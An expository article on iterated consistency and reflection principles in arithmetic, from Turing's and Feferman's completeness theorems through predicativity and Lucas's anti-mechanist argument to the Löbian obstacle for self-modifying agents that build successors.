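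Every finite ordinal has exactly one notation. The ordinal ω has infinitely many, because many different programs output an increasing sequence of finite notations.

The formula that defines the axioms of T_a makes sense for any number a, whether or not a belongs to O. If T is sound and a belongs to O, then T_a is sound. If a is not in O, T_a can be inconsistent even if T is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives an example. Let a be 3·5^e, where the first output of program e is 2^a, the would-be notation for the stage after a. Then T_a contains the theory at 2^a, which includes Con(T_a) as an axiom. T_a therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. No algorithm can decide which numbers belong to O, and no formula of arithmetic defines the set.

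### Turing's theorem for "this program never halts"

**Turing's completeness theorem.** For every true Pi-1 sentence, there is a notation for ω + 1 whose theory proves that sentence.

The proof turns the inconsistent example above into a conditional one. Aaronson, in *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, works it out for a program M that never halts. Consider a program P that lists axioms as follows, and let T_P be the theory with those axioms:

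1. Output the axioms of T.
2. For t = 0, 1, 2, …, run M for t steps. If M has not halted, output Con(T_t). If M has halted, output Con(T_P).

(If T has infinitely many axioms, as PA does, P alternates between the two tasks.) P's instructions mention the theory that P itself defines. This is possible because, by Kleene's recursion theorem, one can always write a program as if it had access to its own code, much as the diagonal lemma lets one construct sentences that refer to themselves.

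Suppose M halts. Then P outputs Con(T_P), so T_P proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem T_P is inconsistent. So if T_P is consistent, M never halts. This argument is elementary enough to formalize in T, so T proves "if Con(T_P), then M never halts". The theory T_P + Con(T_P) therefore proves that M never halts.

This theory is at stage ω + 1. Since M in fact never halts, P outputs the axioms of T followed by Con(T₀), Con(T₁), Con(T₂) and so on, which are exactly the axioms of T_ω. So T_P is T_ω under an unusual description, and adding Con(T_P) gives a version of T_{ω+1}.

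If M halts, the same construction still produces a theory that proves "M never halts", but this theory is inconsistent, and the number intended as its notation lies outside O. The derivation is the same in both cases. The truth of the sentence is needed only to show that the theory belongs to the progression, which is why Turing called the theorem "of no value" as a way of finding proofs.

The proof also doesn't need the infinitely many axioms Con(T₀), Con(T₁), …. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an odd description of T itself would work just as well, one that gives its axioms as "the axioms of T, together with 0 = 1 if M ever halts". Since M never halts, this describes T correctly, and PA proves that if the theory so described is consistent, then M never halts. Turing's proof goes up to ω + 1 only because each finite ordinal has a single notation, so ω is the first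 stage at which a notation can include such a description. One of Aaronson's readers suggested a similar shortcut, in which P outputs 0 = 1 instead of Con(T_P) when M halts. Aaronson agreed that this works and suggested that Turing wanted every added axiom to provably assert the consistency of some theory in the sequence.

### Completeness against invariance

Turing's completeness theorem conflicts with his plan to measure depth, which requires the progression to be *invariant*, meaning that all notations for the same ordinal give the same theorems. If all notations for ω + 1 did, then by the completeness theorem each of those theories would prove every true Pi-1 sentence. But a consistent theory with mechanically recognisable axioms cannot do this, since a machine could then decide which programs halt by searching the theory's proofs. So the notations for ω + 1 do not all give the same theorems.

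Turing proved more generally that an ordinal logic that always becomes stronger as the ordinal increases cannot be invariant. He also described a complete ordinal logic that uses only notations for ω. He wrote that he had intended to use large ordinals with simple descriptions but had ended up with "small ordinals expressed in a very complex and artificial way". Feferman (1998) concluded in *Ordinal logics* that, without a clear reason for choosing one notation over another, ordinal logics are problematic for Turing's purpose.

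Turing did find an invariant ordinal logic, built from a hierarchy of types like those Hilbert and Tarski had considered. Each type has variables for classes of objects of lower types, and the types continue through the transfinite. But this logic is incomplete, because the types beyond the first ω add no new theorems about numbers. Each proof uses only finitely many types, and Turing's rules depend only on their order. Relabeling the types in a proof with finite numbers therefore gives a proof of the same theorem.

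### Local reflection stops at Pi-1

Turing's progression added a form of local reflection at each step. He expected it to prove every true Pi-2 sentence but could not prove this. Pakhomov and colleagues credit him with the wider conjecture that repeated local reflection proves every arithmetical truth. Feferman refuted both conjectures in 1962.

The refutation compares the whole progression with a single theory, T*, which is T plus all true Pi-1 sentences. No machine can recognise the axioms of T*, but it is well defined. T* contains every theory in the local reflection progression. The proof is by transfinite induction. Suppose that T* contains T_b, and consider an axiom at the next stage, "if T_b proves A, then A".

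- If T_b does not prove A, then "T_b does not prove A" is a true Pi-1 sentence. It is an axiom of T*, and it implies the conditional.
- If T_b does prove A, then T* proves A as well, which also implies the conditional.

At a limit stage there is nothing to check, because the theory there is the union of earlier ones.

However, T* cannot prove all true Pi-2 sentences. A machine with an oracle that correctly answers whether any given program halts can recognise the true Pi-1 sentences, and so can list the theorems of T*. (Turing introduced oracle machines in this same paper.) But a version of the argument that proves the halting problem undecidable shows that no machine with this oracle can list exactly the true Pi-2 sentences. If T is sound, T* proves only true sentences, so it must miss some true Pi-2 sentences.

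Combining this with Turing's theorem determines exactly which sentences are provable somewhere in the progression over PA. *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* (Frittaion, 2024) states Feferman's result that these are the sentences provable from PA plus all true Pi-1 sentences, whether each step adds consistency or local reflection. A single step of local reflection is stronger than a single step of consistency, but the two progressions prove the same sentences when every notation in O is allowed.

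### Uniform reflection and the infinite rule

The comparison with T* fails for uniform reflection. By the argument above, T* proves each numerical instance of a uniform reflection axiom, but it may not prove the general statement, which is enough for completeness.

By Feferman's completeness theorem, for every true sentence of arithmetic there is a notation a in O such that iterating uniform reflection over PA up to a proves that sentence. The notation can always be chosen so that its ordinal is less than ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

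This bound is far below ε₀, the ordinal in Gentzen's consistency proof.

Feferman's proof relies on the ω-rule, an infinite rule of inference that derives "for every x, A(x)" from the infinitely many premises A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. In the *recursive* ω-rule, a program must generate the proofs of all the premises. Joseph Shoenfield showed in 1959 that PA with the recursive ω-rule proves every true arithmetical sentence. According to *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021), Feferman then showed that iterated uniform reflection can simulate this rule if the ordinal notation is chosen carefully. If a theory proves "for every x, some earlier theory T_b proves A(x)" and has uniform reflection for T_b, it also proves "for every x, A(x)", as the ω-rule would. A whole proof with the ω-rule is an infinite tree of such steps, and the notation must match the tree's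 structure.

The theorem also needs classical logic. Heyting arithmetic, HA, has the axioms of PA but uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. Albert Dragalin stated, and Frittaion has now proved in full, that iterated uniform reflection over HA proves exactly what HA proves with the recursive ω-rule. This does not include every truth, because every sentence provable in this way is *realizable*, which means roughly that a program can find the objects the sentence says exist and choose a correct side of each "or". "Every program either halts or never halts" is true but not realizable, because no program can decide which programs halt. Iteration over HA does prove every true sentence that contains neither "or" nor "there is". For consistency and local reflection, the situation over HA is the same as over PA.

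### A proof in three steps

Feferman's original proof applies the recursion theorem in increasingly complicated ways, and few logicians know it well. Pakhomov and colleagues found a much shorter proof. It starts from a true arithmetical sentence φ and uses computable linear orders in place of Kleene's notations. A linear order is computable if an algorithm can decide what its elements are and which of any two comes first. It is a well-order if it has no infinite descending sequence, and its positions correspond to ordinals only in that case.

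The first step constructs from φ a computable linear order L that is a well-order exactly if φ is true. The twin prime conjecture gives a simple example. For each number x, a program searches upwards from x for a pair of twin primes, and the numbers it passes through form a block, in descending order. L consists of the blocks for x = 0, 1, 2, … one after another. If there are infinitely many twin primes, every search succeeds, so every block is finite and L has order type ω. Otherwise, the search from some x never ends, so its block is an infinite descending sequence and L is not a well-order.

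Sentences with more quantifiers need a tree instead of a list of searches. If φ is false, some function f supplies counterexamples to it. Each branch of the tree is an attempt to write down such an f, one value at a time, and it ends as soon as a calculation shows that the attempt has failed. An infinite branch is a successful f, so φ is true exactly if every branch is finite. The Kleene–Brouwer order arranges the tree's nodes in a line, with each node after all its descendants and nodes on different branches ordered from left to right. It is a well-order exactly if the tree has no infinite branch.

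ACA₀ proves that φ holds if and only if L is a well-order. ACA₀ is a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. The proof uses ACA₀ rather than PA because PA has no variables for sets, so it cannot state that L is a well-order.

**The second step replaces the well-order with induction.** PA can express transfinite induction along L as an infinite list of axioms, called TI(L), with one axiom for each formula. Any model of PA + TI(L) becomes a model of ACA₀ if we add as its "sets" exactly the collections defined by arithmetical formulas. Because induction along L holds for every formula, the expanded model also satisfies "L is a well-order". Hence every arithmetical sentence that follows from ACA₀ and the well-ordering of L, including φ, already follows from PA + TI(L).

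The third step derives the induction from reflection. Each position a in L has a theory consisting of PA and uniform reflection for the theories at all lower positions. The diagonal lemma provides a formula that defines all these theories at once, so the definition makes sense even if L is not a well-order. PA proves that the theory at a proves induction up to every position b below a. By Löb's theorem, the proof may assume that this claim is provable in PA.

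Assume that PA proves the claim, and let b be any position below a. PA then proves that for every c below b, the theory at b proves induction up to c. The theory at a has uniform reflection for the theory at b, so it proves that induction up to c holds for every c below b. Consider any formula that holds at a position whenever it holds at all lower ones. For each c below b, induction up to c shows that the formula holds everywhere below c, and therefore at c. So it holds everywhere below b, which is induction up to b. PA therefore proves the claim from the assumption that the claim is provable, and by Löb's theorem it proves the claim outright.

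Adding one more position at the top of L gives induction along the whole of L, from which φ follows. As in Turing's proof, the derivation works whether φ is true or false. If φ is false, then L is not a well-order, and the theory that proves φ is unsound.

Pakhomov and colleagues also give a second proof, using only tools that existed by 1956. That year, Kurt Schütte showed how to search systematically for an ω-rule proof of a given sentence. (Logicians usually credit the resulting completeness theorem to Shoenfield's later paper.) If the sentence is true, the search tree has no infinite branch and is itself a proof. Uniform reflection then establishes the tree's lines one after another, again using Löb's theorem. The trees are small enough that the order type is always below ω^(ω²), which already improves on Feferman's bound.

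### How many iterations are necessary

The number of iterations needed to prove a true sentence depends on how many times its quantifiers alternate. A Pi-3 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…", and a Pi-5 sentence has two more alternations. Pakhomov and colleagues proved that for every true Pi-(2n+1) sentence, iterating along some computable order of type ω^n + 1 is enough.

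The proof replaces the order in step 1 with a more economical one from a theorem of Christopher Ash and Julia Knight. If the sentence is true, their order has type ω^n. If it is false, the order has type ω^n(1 + η), where η is the order type of the rational numbers, and is not a well-order. The construction starts with a single point if the sentence is true, or a point followed by a copy of the rationals if it is false. No machine can compute this starting order from the sentence, because that would require deciding whether the sentence is true. Each time every point is replaced by a copy of ω, the question the machine must decide loses two quantifier alternations, and after n replacements the order is computable. The final "+ 1" is the extra position that step 3 requires.

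For each n ≥ 1, there is a true Pi-2n sentence that cannot be proved by iterating uniform reflection along any computable order of type ω^n or less. The argument resembles the one against local reflection. The statement that part of a computable order fits inside a given ordinal below ω^n has limited quantifier complexity, so a single sound theory proves everything provable along any of these orders. This theory consists of reflection iterated along the standard notation for ω^n, plus all true Sigma-2n sentences, which begin with "there is" where Pi-2n sentences begin with "for every". A Sigma-2n formula can define the set of theorems of this theory, but no Sigma-2n formula defines the set of true Pi-2n sentences, so the theory does not prove at least one of them.

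The bounds are higher for notations in Kleene's O, which carry more information than a computable order. From a notation, a machine can distinguish successor positions from limit positions, find the position just before a successor, and generate a sequence that approaches a limit. To provide this information, the construction again replaces each point of the order with a copy of ω, which raises the bound from ω^n + 1 to ω^(n+1) + 1.

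| True sentences | Sufficient type of computable order | Sufficient ordinal for a notation in O |
|---|---|---|
| Pi-1 | 2 | ω + 1 |
| Pi-3 | ω + 1 | ω² + 1 |
| Pi-5 | ω² + 1 | ω³ + 1 |
| Pi-(2n+1) | ω^n + 1 | ω^(n+1) + 1 |

For Pi-1 sentences, the bound for notations in O is the stage given by Turing's theorem. With computable orders, a finite order is enough, because the program for the order can encode the sentence by searching for a counterexample and adding an infinite descending sequence if it finds one. This encoding is impossible for finite ordinals in O because each has only one notation.

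Notations in O for ordinals below ω^ω are enough to reach every true arithmetical sentence, and no smaller bound works for all of them. Jens Erik Fenstad claimed a similar result in 1968, but Steven Savitt found a mistake in the proof the following year. It is still open whether ω^(n+1) + 1 is the exact bound for each class of sentences, although Pakhomov and colleagues suspect that their methods would settle this easily.

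Feferman's theorem can be read as a negative result about measuring strength. If every true sentence is provable within ω^ω iterations for some notation, then the smallest ordinal at which a sentence becomes provable says little about how strong the sentence is. If one fixes a natural system of notations, such as the nested lists for ordinals below ε₀, the length of the iteration does reflect the strength of the theory, and logicians use it as a measure. But with a fixed notation for ω^ω, all the iterations up to that point form one theory with mechanically recognisable axioms, so by Gödel's first theorem it leaves some truths unproved.

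A path through O selects one notation for every ordinal that O can name, each extending the earlier ones. Following a single path would avoid having to choose a new notation for each sentence. According to Walsh, Feferman showed that iterated uniform reflection along some paths proves every arithmetical truth. Along other paths, it fails to prove some truths, including some true Pi-1 sentences. Feferman and Clifford Spector proved that any path that yields all true Pi-1 sentences is more complicated to define than O itself, according to an explanation by the logician François Dorais that Aaronson includes in an update to his post.

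## Whether climbing the hierarchy yields new knowledge

Turing's and Feferman's constructions produce a proof of a sentence whether or not the sentence is true, so to learn anything from such a proof, a person must find out whether the theory used in it belongs to the progression.

### Recognising a good notation

The number that Turing's method supplies for a program M belongs to O if and only if M never halts, so checking that the number is a valid notation requires determining whether M halts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feferman's theorem has the same circularity, because recognising a suitable notation for proving a sentence is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true.

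The logician Torkel Franzén, who wrote a book about progressions, did not see how the completeness theorems could matter to a debate about what people can know in mathematics. *Re: Progressions of theories* (Franzén, 2003) discusses the philosopher Stewart Shapiro's remark that a person who could recognise every notation in O could use Feferman's progression to settle every arithmetical question. Such a person would not need the progression, because a machine can compute from any sentence φ a number that belongs to O exactly if φ is true. Recognising members of O would therefore settle φ without any reflection axioms. Franzén did accept the weaker claim that if we know that a is a notation for an ordinal, then T_a formalises part of what we implicitly know.

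One could instead follow a single path through O that yields every arithmetical truth, but Walsh points out that no such path has a Sigma-1-1 definition. Such a definition has the form "there is a set of numbers X such that …", where all the remaining quantifiers range over numbers. The set of arithmetical truths does have a Sigma-1-1 definition, because a sentence is true if some set obeys Tarski's clauses and contains it. The path is therefore harder to identify than the truths it leads to.

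Some paths are defined in the opposite form, "for every set of numbers X, …", but they do not help either. Kreisel (1972), in *Which number theoretic problems can be solved in recursive progressions on Π11-paths*, proved that if a progression along such a path decides all the sentences A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, then an algorithm can decide them too. The progression therefore can't decide for every program whether it halts, since no algorithm can.

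Consistency proofs in Gentzen's style have a similar weakness. Kreisel showed that induction along a contrived order of type ω is enough to prove the consistency of any consistent theory T with mechanically recognisable axioms. One such order lists the numbers as usual, except that if some number codes a contradiction in T, that number and all later ones come in reverse. If T is consistent, this is the usual order. If T is inconsistent, the order contains an infinite descending sequence, so induction along it implies that T is consistent. But a person who doubts T has no reason to trust that induction. Contrived descriptions can also make induction too weak. Lev Beklemishev showed that for any such T and any computable ordinal, however large, induction along some description of that ordinal fails to prove that T is consistent.

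### Natural notations and natural theories

These examples all rely on notations that logicians made up for the purpose. One reply is to fix a well-behaved system of notations in advance and study the theories along it. Franzén (2004), in *Transfinite Progressions*, says this approach has given precise results about the relative strength of theories, but considers Turing's and Feferman's approach better suited to questions about mathematical knowledge.

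Beklemishev's version starts from EA⁺, a theory much weaker than PA, and adds consistency statements along a natural system of notations. A theory's Pi-1 ordinal measures how many of these stages it includes. For PA it is ε₀, the ordinal in Gentzen's proof, and for PA + Con(PA) it is ε₀·2. The measure is informative only if the theory proves the same Pi-1 sentences as some stage. This is often true of theories that mathematicians use, but not of all theories. For theories that meet this condition, the ordinal provides the ranking by depth that Turing wanted.

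The theories that mathematicians use also appear to fall into a single order of strength. Logicians call a theory U at least as strong as T if a suitable base theory proves that Con(U) implies Con(T). Some pairs of consistent theories are incomparable by this measure, and some infinite sequences of theories get weaker at every step, but every known example relies on self-reference or a similar trick. The theories that arose in practice range from fragments of arithmetic through PA and ZF to strong extensions of set theory. Any two of these seem to be comparable, and no infinite descending sequence of them has been found. In technical terms, consistency strength appears to pre-well-order them ("pre" because different theories can be equally strong).

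Some of these extensions of set theory contradict one another, but they are still comparable in strength, and for any two of them, one proves all the arithmetical sentences that the other proves. This is some reassurance for anyone climbing the hierarchy, since different natural extensions do not lead to conflicting arithmetic. But the evidence consists of examples, and logicians have no definition of "natural" precise enough to turn the pattern into a theorem. Walsh allows that the pattern could be an illusion caused by a shortage of examples.

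Two theorems by Pakhomov and Walsh explain part of the pattern. They concern extensions of ACA₀ that are Pi-1-1-sound, which means that any theorem of the form "for every set of numbers X, …" is true. The first theorem shows that no infinite sequence of such theories exists in which each proves that the next is sound in this sense. Each theory therefore has an ordinal rank. The second shows that if the theory also extends a somewhat stronger base theory, its rank equals the ordinal that Gentzen-style analysis assigns to it.

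The other theorem, by Antonio Montalbán and Walsh, concerns computable rules for strengthening a sentence φ. Suppose a rule always adds something to φ but never more than the consistency of T + φ, and stronger inputs never produce weaker outputs. Then, for arbitrarily strong true inputs, the rule adds exactly that consistency statement. Adding consistency is therefore less arbitrary than it might seem. Neither theorem gives a reason to believe the next theory is sound.

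### Progressions that must justify each step

Kreisel proposed a condition that excludes contrived notations without defining "natural". In an *autonomous* progression, one may move to the theory indexed by a notation *a* only after proving, in a theory already reached, that *a* describes a well-order. Strahm (2016), in *Unfolding schematic systems*, calls this the crucial condition missing from the earlier proposals. Turing's notation fails the condition because the claim that it names an ordinal implies the sentence it is supposed to help prove. Any theory that could justify the step would therefore already prove that sentence.

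The claim that an ordering is a well-order is about sets of numbers, so these theories have variables for sets as well as numbers. Predicativism, a view advocated by Henri Poincaré, Bertrand Russell and Hermann Weyl, requires each set to be built from what is already available. Kreisel, Feferman and Schütte used these theories to investigate which ordinals a predicativist who accepts the natural numbers could prove to be well-ordered.

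The answer uses a family of functions named after Oswald Veblen. The first is φ₀(β) = ω^β. φ₁ lists the ordinals that φ₀ leaves unchanged, which are ε₀, ε₁ and so on. φ₂ lists the ordinals that φ₁ leaves unchanged, and the family continues through the transfinite. Roughly, if a predicativist has reached an ordinal α, the theories available there prove that φ_α(0) is well-ordered, which allows a move to that ordinal. Starting from 1, the first move leads to φ₁(0) = ε₀ and the second to φ_{ε₀}(0). The limit of this sequence is Γ₀ ("gamma-zero"), the first ordinal α for which φ_α(0) = α. In the early 1960s Feferman and Schütte independently found that autonomous progressions reach every ordinal below Γ₀ but not Γ₀, because any proof makes only finitely many moves and every move from below Γ₀ ends below Γ₀.

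One objection to this analysis is that our conception of the natural numbers does not obviously include the idea of a well-order. Feferman later developed a method called unfolding, which does not assume this idea. Unfolding a theory means working out which operations and predicates, and which principles about them, someone who accepts the theory ought to accept as well. Strahm reports that unfolding only the operations of a simple theory of numbers gives a theory as strong as PA, while the full unfolding again has the limit Γ₀.

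Weaver argues in *Predicativity Beyond Γ0* that no coherent position would accept every ordinal below Γ₀ but not Γ₀ itself. Essentially the same argument leads from each ordinal in the sequence 1, ε₀, φ_{ε₀}(0), … to the next. A predicativist who understands this argument and accepts ordinary induction should be able to conclude that every ordinal in the sequence is well-ordered, and therefore that their limit, Γ₀, is too.

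In an autonomous progression, a rule lets the predicativist conclude *A* after proving that *a* describes a well-order and that the theory at *a* proves *A*. The corresponding axiom is the conditional "if *a* describes a well-order and the theory at *a* proves *A*, then *A*". The predicativist can reach every ordinal below Γ₀ with the rule, and Γ₀ and beyond with the axiom. Weaver asks why someone who trusts every use of the rule would not accept the axiom.

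Formal theories commonly have a rule without the corresponding axiom. If a sound theory T proves □A, it also proves A, but by Löb's theorem it proves the conditional □A → A only if it proves A. Weaver's challenge concerns a person who understands why the rule is valid, and it is much harder to see what would stop that person from accepting the conditional.

Kreisel first answered that the general principle refers to the concept of predicative proof, which has no place in predicative mathematics. Weaver replies that each use of the rule depends on this concept just as much as the principle does. On Weaver's reading, Kreisel's second answer was that later proofs in the sequence use sets not yet available at earlier stages, so the predicativist can never judge all the proofs together. But the same restriction would prevent the predicativist from reaching even stage ω, because that requires recognising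 that all the finite stages exist.

Weaver also argues that predicativists are not entitled to the rule. A proof that a describes a well-order establishes induction along a for sets. But inferring that the theory at a is sound requires induction for the property "the theory at b is sound", which the language of these theories cannot express. Weaver concludes that the autonomous systems allow too much by predicative standards, but too little for anyone who grants them the rule. Weaver's own analysis of predicativism reaches the small Veblen ordinal and larger ones, all well above Γ₀.

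Part of Weaver's case applies to any attempt to state exactly what a rational person would accept. If we can show that the person would accept every statement in some set, the person should be able to see this too, and so accept that the set is consistent. Weaver allows for exceptions, such as a finitist who does not recognise infinite sets and so cannot consider an infinite set of statements as a whole.

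### Whether accepting a theory commits one to its soundness

This reasoning assumes that people who accept a theory should also accept that it is consistent, or even sound. Gödel made the same assumption when he described the axioms that come from reflecting on provability as "exactly as evident and justified as those with which you started". The philosopher Walter Dean calls this the *implicit commitment thesis*, which holds that anyone who accepts a theory's axioms is also committed to further statements in its language that the axioms do not prove, typically consistency statements and reflection principles. Welch motivates the idea in *Truth and Turing* by asking who would work in PA while believing that Con(PA) was false.

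Dean doubts that the thesis holds for every theory, because some philosophical positions amount to accepting one particular theory and nothing stronger. William Tait, for example, identified finitist reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). If accepting PRA meant accepting its uniform reflection principle, Tait's finitist would be committed to all of PA, which goes beyond finitist mathematics. Daniel Isaacson similarly held that PA contains everything we can see to be true from our understanding of arithmetic alone, and that the truths it leaves out depend on higher-order concepts.

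Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai responded with a formal theory of commitment. Roughly, it has two principles:

- Someone who accepts a theory is committed to "for every number x, if A(x) is an axiom, then A(x)", for each formula A.
- Commitments do not depend on how one presents the theory. If elementary reasoning shows that everything provable from one list of axioms is also provable from another, then accepting the second list brings all the commitments of the first.

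The first principle applies only to axioms, but one can present a theory with all its theorems as axioms. By the second principle, anyone who accepts the original theory also has the commitments that come with accepting this version, including uniform reflection. Tait's finitist would have to reject one of the two principles.

A more cautious option is to defend the thesis only for consistency, as Leon Horsten does in *On Reflection*. Horsten analyses how a person might come to know that a theory is consistent by reflecting on what accepting it presupposes, but does not claim that a similar process gives knowledge of uniform reflection.

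Under the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts the consistent but unsound theory U = PA + ¬Con(PA) is also committed to Con(U), which contradicts U. A person who relies on the thesis should therefore ask, before accepting a theory, whether the whole progression that starts from it is consistent. Implicit commitment at best passes on whatever justification the person has for the original theory, and it can't correct a mistake in that theory.

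### Lucas's argument that minds are not machines

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that the ability to go beyond any given theory distinguishes minds from machines. Suppose a machine lists exactly the mathematical sentences that a human mind can establish. The machine corresponds to a formal system, so there is a Gödel sentence that it never lists. But a person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that this sentence is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can be a complete model of the mind.

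Paul Benacerraf and Hilary Putnam soon objected that Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, so Lucas needs to know that the mind in question is consistent. Lucas had already argued that people are entitled to say they are consistent apart from mistakes, because they can resolve to withdraw a claim whenever they discover a contradiction. But Feferman points out in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought* that even an idealised mathematician who corrects every error may not know with mathematical certainty that the result is consistent.

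Another objection is that writing down a machine's Gödel sentence requires an exact description of the machine. People could be machines, and could have good empirical evidence of this, without ever obtaining such a description of themselves. Gödel acknowledged this possibility, and his conclusion was weaker than Lucas's. He held that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are arithmetical problems that no human proof can settle.

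Another possible answer to Lucas is to build a machine that adds its own Gödel sentences, which he anticipated. If the machine adds them by a fixed rule, the whole process is another formal system, and a person can find that system's Gödel sentence too. The first infinite stage of this contest corresponds to T_ω, and later stages continue along the ordinals.

The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a person has no advantage over a machine in climbing the hierarchy. To continue past stage α, a person needs a notation for α. If the person has a systematic method of producing notations, a machine can use the same method. Douglas Hofstadter developed this answer in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), using a theorem of Alonzo Church and Kleene. If a program lists only genuine ordinal notations, all the ordinals it names lie below some larger ordinal that also has a notation. Therefore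 no algorithm can name every ordinal that has a notation, and each new system of names requires a new idea.

Hofstadter concluded that any particular person will eventually reach an ordinal too complicated for them to continue. A formal system at that level would still be incomplete, but the person could no longer outdo it. To outdo every such system, the mind in Lucas's argument would have to keep recognising new ordinal notations without relying on any algorithm, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think people can do this.

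## The hierarchy applied to agents that build successors

An artificial agent that can write programs might build another agent to pursue its goals. It might also rewrite its own code, which amounts to building a successor and handing control to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied what such an agent could prove about its successor in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (October 2013). Most self-modifications should leave most of an agent unchanged, including its goals and its mathematics, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that approve the construction of agents much like themselves. The design would then repeat from one generation to the next like a pattern of tiles.

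They developed the work at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a follow-up paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains the motive. Agents that can improve themselves may become far more intelligent than humans, and whether the result serves human interests would then depend partly on how reliably the first agent reasons about its later versions.

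### An agent that acts only on proof

Suppose an agent reasons in a theory T that includes PA and can also describe the agent's surroundings. It has a goal G and a list of possible actions. Write Do(b) for the statement that action b takes place. The agent performs b only if it has found a proof in T of Do(b) → G. (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's version also allows actions that provably change nothing important, so that an agent with no good plan can safely stay idle.)

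One of the actions, s, is to build a successor and switch it on. The successor has the same goal and follows the same rule, but looks for its proofs in a theory U. Before building it, the parent needs a proof in T of Do(s) → G.

If the parent could get this proof by working out exactly what the successor will do and showing that this achieves G, it could do the same thing itself. The reason for building a successor is usually that it will find plans the parent has not found. *Vingean reflection* compares the parent to the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, who could not foresee its moves but had good grounds to believe that it would play to win, because they knew how it searched through possible games. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, requires the parent to reason about its successor in this more abstract way. In the formalism,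 the parent's proof may mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, as in "for every action b", and may not single one out. The parent can verify, for instance, that the successor's motors stay off until a valid proof arrives.

The parent's proof would then go as follows:

1. Do(s) → for every b, if the successor performs b, then U proves Do(b) → G. (The parent learns this by reading the successor's code.)
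2. Do(s) → the successor performs some action.
3. Do(s) → there is a b such that Do(b), and U proves Do(b) → G. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Do(s) → there is a b such that Do(b), and Do(b) → G.
5. Do(s) → G. (From 4.)

Weaver (2013) states line 2 as a separate assumption in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. This assumption is harmless if, for example, the successor can always fall back on a slow method that is sure to work.

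The difficult step is from line 3 to line 4, where the parent has to infer that Do(b) → G is true from the fact that U proves it. The parent doesn't know which b the successor will choose, so it needs this inference for every b, which is an instance of uniform reflection for U. If the list of actions is finite, a finite number of local reflection axioms is enough.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the successor reasons in the parent's own theory, so that U is T. The parent must prove in T, for each action b, that if T proves Do(b) → G, then Do(b) → G. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves Do(b) → G. So the parent can trust the successor's proofs in general only if it has already proved that every action open to the successor achieves the goal. In that case the successor doesn't need to search for a proof, because any action it chose would be acceptable. The Löbian obstacle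 is that the parent cannot conclude that its successor will be right, even if it knows exactly how the successor reasons and reasons the same way itself.

The designers also cannot write the missing axioms into T, because any theory with local reflection for itself is inconsistent. Halbach (2026) shows this in a few lines in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* suggests keeping the belief in soundness outside the logic. The agent would reason in a logic L and hold a "metalogical" belief that L is reliable, which would cover proofs in L from any source. A reader replied that the agent's beliefs as a whole then form a new system, L′, which includes the belief that L is reliable but not the belief that L′ is. The agent can therefore delegate to agents that use L, but not to agents that use L′, so the suggestion amounts to the first step up the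 hierarchy.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not offer their model as a design for a real AI. An agent in the real world can almost never prove that an action will achieve its goal, because hardware fails and the agent's knowledge of its surroundings is uncertain. A commenter in the discussion of *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post from December 2013, explained that MIRI studied proof anyway because researchers understood deductive logic well and had no comparable theory of probabilistic reasoning about logical statements. The commenter allowed that the problem might disappear once agents reason with probabilities, but saw no strong reason to expect this. The commenter also expected an AI to use deduction when reasoning about another AI's source code, even if it needed probabilities to connect the results to the physical machine. Some computer scientists do want proofs to govern self-modification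 in practice. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each modification.

### Agents with levels

Löb's theorem does not prevent the parent from trusting a theory weaker than its own. In the progression that starts from T and adds uniform reflection at each step, along one natural system of notations, an agent at level α reasons in T_α. Its theory contains uniform reflection for every T_β with β < α, so it can complete the proof above for a successor at any lower level.

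A parent agent cannot trust the theory of a successor at its own level, because of the Löbian obstacle. It cannot trust the theory of a successor at a higher level either, because that theory includes the parent's own, which the parent would also have to trust. Each successor must therefore be at a lower level than its parent. Since the levels are ordinals, which cannot descend forever, every chain of successors is finite.

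An agent at level 3 can have successors at levels 2, 1 and 0, after which the line ends. T_ω contains uniform reflection for each Tₙ, so an agent at level ω can approve a successor at any finite level, such as one million. But it has to choose the level, and a successor at level one million can have at most a million generations after it. The agent can't postpone the choice by building a successor that will settle on a finite level later, because it would then have to trust all the theories Tₙ at once. That is the same as trusting T_ω, the agent's own theory, since any proof in T_ω uses only finitely many axioms and so is already a proof in some Tₙ.

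Starting at level ω·2 allows two such choices. The first agent picks a successor at level ω + n for some finite n, and when the line of successors reaches level ω, the agent there picks a new finite number as its successor's level. At ω², the first agent can also choose how many such choices its descendants will have. Larger ordinals let agents postpone the end in more elaborate ways, but every line of successors still ends after finitely many steps.

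### The mathematics lost on the way down

Each generation is also weaker at mathematics than the one before, as Goodstein sequences illustrate. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents, and their exponents in turn, also written in base 2. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written in base 3 the same way, every 3 is changed to a 4, 1 is subtracted, and so on. For example, 4 is 2², so the next term is 3³ − 1 = 26. In base 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, so the term after that is 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41, followed by 60 and 83.

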